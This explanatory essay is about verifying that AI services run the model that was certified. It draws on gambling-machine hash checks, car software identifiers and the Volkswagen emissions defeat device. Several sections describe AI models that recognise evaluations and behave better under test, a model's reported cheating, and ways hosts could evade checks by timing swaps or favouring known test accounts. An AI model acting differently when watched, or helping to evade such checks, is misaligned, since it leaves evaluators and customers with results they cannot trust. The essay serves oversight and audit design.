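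4. Once the machine is in use, an inspector has it recompute the hashes and compares them with those on record.

The industry calls these hashes "signatures". GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), a paper from a testing laboratory, explains that a match shows the regulator that the machine has the software the laboratory certified.

The inspection can be quick. Under the Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication*, an inspector connects to a port inside the cabinet without opening the locked compartment that holds the game's circuit board. The machine has to finish the check within 20 minutes and without a restart. The Washington State Gambling Commission wrote its own program for the comparison and offers it on its page *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*.

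NIGC's *IT-112 System Verification and Authentication Participant Guide* (2018), a training guide from the US regulator of tribal casinos, notes that a program submitted to a laboratory may go through two or three versions or more, and that the laboratory assigns a signature both before and after testing. An AI evaluator who received several checkpoints could do the same, so that nobody later confuses the first with the last.

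Gaming machines also check themselves. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a check whenever someone turns the machine on, resets the game or opens the door. If the check fails, the machine stays unplayable until an operator intervenes. In Ontario, AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* also requires the software to stop safely and each result to go into an unalterable report that the regulator can access.

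In Nevada, only a licensed manufacturer with the chair's prior written approval may modify a machine, and any change to the programs that determine wins and losses counts as a modification. New artwork or sound doesn't count unless players need it to understand the game. In an emergency, the chair can orally approve a fix needed to prevent cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to apply in writing.

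A manufacturer that learns that an approved machine no longer meets the rules has three business days to tell the Board. The chair can revoke the approval, and the revocation stays in force while the manufacturer appeals. The casino is also responsible, because under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required* (2020), anyone who operates an unapproved or significantly modified machine faces disciplinary action. A similar rule for AI would cover hosts as well as developers.

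### Games that run on servers

Some casino games run partly on a central server, which makes them the closest parallel to an AI service. Nevada requires the server to check its game programs at least once every 24 hours and on request, and to keep the results for at least 90 days. Administrator access requires two people, and the server logs who added, removed or altered a program, when and why.

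The daily check would be weak on its own, because a host that knew it ran at midnight could serve a cheaper model for 23 hours and restore the certified one in time. Unannounced checks make this risky, and the change log should show the swaps if the host can't edit it.

Another weakness is that the machine computes its own hashes, so a rigged machine could keep the approved files for inspection and run others. Nevada's standards reduce this risk by protecting the checking program from alteration and by requiring machines to search their storage for programs that shouldn't be there. The inspector can also add a new key to the calculation each time, which prevents the machine from reusing a stored answer. The machine could still compute the right answer from files it doesn't run, and ruling that out for a remote AI service requires attestation or re-running.

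An AI certificate should also avoid SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so someone could get a harmless file approved and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

Even a perfect hash check would provide less information about an AI model than about a slot machine. Nevada requires every machine to have a mathematically demonstrable payout of at least 75% of the money wagered. For a game of chance, the laboratory can calculate the payout from the program, so a matching hash also confirms the payout. But nobody can calculate from a language model's weights how often it will give dangerous advice. A matching hash shows only that the model is the one that was tested, and the test results may not predict what it does in use.

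Nevada's standards address a small version of this problem in games of skill, where the payout depends on the players as well as the program. For games that use equipment such as motion sensors, the machine calculates its actual payout every 10,000 games and compares it with the theoretical payout. If the two differ by more than 4% in three consecutive calculations, the machine stops. This check applies even when every file has the right hash.

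### Software identifiers in cars

Car makers update their software far more often than slot-machine makers do, and UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires them to keep track of that software. Many countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type and the manufacturer may then sell any number of cars built to it. The regulation links the software in each car to that approval.

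The RX software identification number, or RXSWIN, links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number electronically through a standard port and look up the approval it refers to. If the car doesn't store the number, the manufacturer has to tell the authority which software versions belong to the approval.

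For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software it covers before and after every update, including version numbers and data for checking the files, such as hashes. The manufacturer also records the update's purpose, which vehicles should receive it and whether it could affect an approved system. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the RXSWIN changes. Otherwise, it stays the same and the register lists the new version.

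This arrangement would suit an AI service with permitted ranges, such as Tern Support 2. The service could show customers one identifier for its certified configuration, while a register listed the hashes of each permitted version and the dates it ran. A holiday notice would add a line to the register without ending the certificate.

However, the RXSWIN is a label that the manufacturer assigns, and the manufacturer is also the first to judge whether an update affects the approval. The authority audits the manufacturer's update process and certifies it for up to three years, so a mistaken or dishonest judgement may go unnoticed between audits. An AI identifier would have the same weakness unless the evaluator controlled the register or hardware signed the identifier.

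### A car that recognised its test

Checking the software's identity would not have helped in the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, had fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too.

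Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but further tests by California's regulator showed little improvement. The company admitted the real cause in September 2015, after US regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The engine software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced their effect in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

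The cars on sale had the same software as the cars that passed, so a hash would have matched and an RXSWIN would have pointed to a valid approval. The regulators had approved that software without knowing that it contained a switch.

The EU had already been working on a road test, and from September 2017 it required new types of car to pass one in ordinary traffic while carrying portable instruments. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly to allow for measurement error. The EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. Manufacturers also have to tell the approval authority about software that adjusts emission controls to driving conditions.

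Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Together, these changes made tests harder to recognise, required manufacturers to disclose any switches, and gave authorities that had not approved the car a reason to look for problems.

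### When an AI model notices a test

An AI provider could copy Volkswagen's method by recognising an evaluator's account and sending that account's requests to a better model. Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts could expose this, as could attestation covering all traffic. A single model that behaves differently when it detects a test is harder to catch, because its weights, prompt and filters are all the certified ones.

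Evaluators already see signs of this. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for goals far beyond the task at hand. Recognising a test is therefore not proof of a hidden plan, but if a model is more careful during a test than in use, the result will still be too favourable.

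The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because engineers wrote the car's switch and investigators could find it in the code. A model, however, may learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and nobody can find that distinction simply by reading the weights. A developer could therefore publish accurate results for the right model and still unknowingly mislead its customers.

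Better behaviour in later tests may not show that the problem is fixed either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misconduct. If a future model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR argues that tests before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

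An inspector can look for a difference between tests and use by sampling real conversations. Suppose Tern broke the refund policy in 1 of 1,000 test conversations, and reviewers then find that it broke the policy in 30 of 2,000 real ones. If the true failure rate were the same in both settings, each of the 31 failures would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling in the test. The probability that at most one did is

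$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{31} + 31\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{30} \approx 0.00006$$

or about 1 in 17,000. Tern clearly does worse in use, but the real conversations may simply be harder. To find out, the evaluator can put those 2,000 conversations through the original test environment. If Tern now follows the policy in nearly all of them, it is probably responding to the setting. If it fails about as often as before, the original test was too easy. Reviewers need permission to read customers' messages and should remove personal details first.

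### How many units to inspect

A regulator can't check every slot machine every day, so it has to choose a sample. If a share $f$ of the machines differ from the approved version and the inspector picks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For $f = 0.02$ and a 95% chance, the inspector needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

and therefore 149 checks. The total number of machines hardly matters if it is large. In a group of only 1,000, with 20 altered machines, 138 checks are enough, because the inspector doesn't check the same machine twice.

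If all 149 machines match, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the total differ, but cannot rule out that some do. If one machine in 1,000 differed, a sample of 149 would miss it 86% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. The calculation also assumes that a check always detects an altered machine. If checks detected only 60% of the altered machines they examined, and 2% of all machines were altered, the inspector would need 249 checks for a 95% chance of detecting one.

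For an AI service, the inspector first has to decide what counts as one unit. A large model may run across several servers at once, so a single server doesn't always hold a complete copy. The host also adds copies when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Several units are possible:

| Unit | What 149 matching checks support | What the sample can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy of the model | Fewer than about 2% of copies differed at the time | One faulty copy that handles a large share of the traffic |
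| Request | Fewer than about 2% of replies came from a different configuration | Faults concentrated on a few customers |
| Customer account | Fewer than about 2% of accounts got a different configuration when checked | Changes at other times of day |
| Hour of operation | The service differed in fewer than about 2% of hours, if each check covers all copies | Brief changes between checks |

For a certificate that customers rely on, requests are usually the best unit to sample, because each copy of the model is then weighted by the number of requests it answers. Suppose a service has 5,000 copies of a model, and 100 of them are faulty but receive 10% of the requests. A randomly chosen copy has a 2% chance of being faulty, while a randomly chosen request has a 10% chance of being answered by a faulty copy.

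The draws also have to be independent. In the Claude misrouting of 2025, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Sending 149 requests from one account might reveal little more than sending one, so the inspector should use one request from each of 149 accounts. Each reply also needs a record, such as a valid attestation, that shows which configuration produced it. If the inspector has only the reply's text, the query-based tests described earlier may need thousands of requests.

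The host shouldn't choose the sample, because it could steer the inspector away from a region that runs the cheaper copy.

### What to do after a mismatch

Suppose an inspector finds that 3 of 149 replies from Tern came from a 4-bit copy instead of the certified 8-bit one. The estimated share is 2%, but the sample is consistent with anything from about 0.4% to 5.8%. Under Tern's manifest, the certificate lapses if the host serves any copy other than the certified one. The host and the evaluator need to act in an order that protects customers and preserves the evidence.

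1. **Preserve the evidence.** The host takes the affected copies out of service but doesn't delete or reinstall them. It saves their files, hashes, settings, routing logs and change records, and gives the inspector a signed list. Some evidence exists only in working memory, and for this reason Missouri requires gambling machines to let inspectors copy it. The host also stops any automatic deletion of old logs.
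2. **Find the cause.** The inspector establishes when the 4-bit copy first ran, who installed it and which requests it answered, then lets the host correct factual errors before reaching a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured opportunity of this kind, with safeguards against undue influence from the company.
3. **Restore or retest.** The host either returns all traffic to the certified copy or asks the evaluator to test the 4-bit one. If it restores the old configuration, the evaluator checks the hashes and runs a short test before reinstating the certificate.
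4. **Notify those who relied on the certificate.** The host tells the shop, the evaluator and any regulator which results no longer applied, for how long and to what share of requests. The shop reviews refunds that the wrong copy refused and contacts the customers concerned.
5. **Impose a sanction.** Its severity depends on the cause, the harm and how promptly the host reported the problem.

The second step has to establish whether the mismatch came from a fault, an undisclosed cost saving or deception. A failed installation that put old files on a few servers is a fault, even if it saved money. A change order to cut costs by using 4-bit weights suggests an undisclosed saving. The engineers may have believed that customers wouldn't notice a difference, but they still broke the terms of the certificate. Evidence of deception would include altered logs, false answers to the inspector or special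 treatment for known test accounts.

Special treatment can show up in the numbers. Suppose the inspector takes 149 replies from the evaluator's known account and 149 from ordinary accounts, and finds 12 mismatches, all among the ordinary accounts. If both groups had the same risk, the chance of that would be

$$\frac{\binom{149}{12}}{\binom{298}{12}} \approx 0.0002$$

or about 1 in 5,000. The host may still have an innocent explanation, such as serving the evaluator from another region. Internal messages or routing rules that name the evaluator's account would be much stronger evidence of intent.

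The right interim measure also depends on the service. A slot machine can be switched off, because nobody suffers much if a game is unavailable. If a hospital uses an AI service to sort urgent messages, switching it off without a replacement might do more harm than leaving a slightly less accurate copy running. The service's certificate should name a fallback, such as the previous certified version or human staff.

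Sanctions should leave the host better off reporting a mismatch than hiding it. If the host reports a fault within three business days, paying for the retest and compensating customers may be enough. If it saved money through a change it didn't disclose, it should also give up the savings and pay a penalty, since otherwise it risks nothing by trying. Deception justifies revoking the certificate and rechecking the host's other certificates, because the evaluator can no longer rely on the host's records.

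### What the AI Office and the FRONTIER Act could do

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider meets its duties, if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the board of national representatives. When it requests access to the model, which can include source code, it must state the legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.

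The proposed FRONTIER Act relies more on what developers publish. The July text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about any subject its transparency report must cover. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The table compares both laws with the five steps.

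| Step | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Very large developers and their auditors keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years |
| Find the cause | The AI Office or its experts can test the model | The government can order an extra assessment of a very large developer |
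| Restore or retest | The Commission can request compliance, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A court can order compliance; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Notify | Providers keep documentation current for companies that build on the model and report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | Developers report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours |
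| Sanction | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately |

The American ban would cover a developer that tested one checkpoint for catastrophic risks, released another and knowingly let readers think the results described the released model. This would probably convey a false impression even if every number were correct. The good-faith exception would protect a developer that compared the hashes but got a false match from a faulty tool. It should not protect one that never compared them and had reason to doubt the match, although a prosecutor would still have to show the developer knew the impression was false.

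Very large developers would face a stricter rule for the reports they file with the Under Secretary after each assessment by a licensed auditor. A material misrepresentation or omission in these reports carries the same penalty, but the bill doesn't say that the developer must have made it knowingly. If the auditor determines that a statement in one of these reports is no longer accurate, it must report that within seven days, the same deadline as for a finding that is no longer valid.

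It is less certain how the daily penalty would apply to a false transparency report. If the violation continues for as long as the report stays online, the penalty could reach $100 million after 100 days. If the violation is only making the statement, the developer could argue that it happened on one day. Even the larger penalty might not deter a very large company. A developer that spends $10 million a day on serving its models could save $1.5 million a day by moving 30% of that work to a copy that costs half as much. That is more than the maximum penalty of $1 million a day, even if the government were certain to prove its case. Lost customers and lawsuits might deter the company more.

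A developer that defies an emergency suspension would face up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals who wilfully break the order could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties apply only after the government has found or provisionally determined that an imminent catastrophic risk exists, so they would rarely help a customer who received a cheaper model.

Several kinds of mismatch would probably escape both Article 92 and the American ban on false reports:

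- **Substitution by a host.** A host usually counts as neither the model's provider under EU law nor a frontier developer under the bill. The AI Office could test the developer's model and find nothing wrong with it.
- **A small change after the report.** A transparency report that was accurate on release day doesn't become a knowing falsehood because the developer later weakens a filter. The bill requires a new report only after a substantial modification. In the EU, the change might breach a duty if it affected systemic risk, but not if it merely made the service worse at ordinary tasks.
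- **A misleading score on an ordinary benchmark.** The transparency report has to cover assessments of catastrophic risk, not ratings for pleasant conversation. The Llama 4 Maverick mismatch would have fallen outside that ban even if the model had been large enough for the bill to cover.
- **A careful developer's honest mistake.** The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and EU fines require intent or negligence. The AI Office could still ask for a correction if the mistake put the developer in breach of its duties.

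The rules only partly cover a model that behaves better when tested than in use. If the developer doesn't know about the difference, the results it publishes are not knowingly false. The bill would require an incident report if the model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The AI Office could investigate the same behaviour as a systemic risk, but the model might also recognise the Office's tests and behave better during them.

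Customers would have to handle the other cases through contracts or general consumer law, which already prohibits many misleading claims. A contract with a host could borrow the best parts of the gambling rules by requiring unannounced checks, 90 days of logs, notice within three business days and approval before any change to the certified parts. It could also require the host to refund the price difference for every day it served something else.
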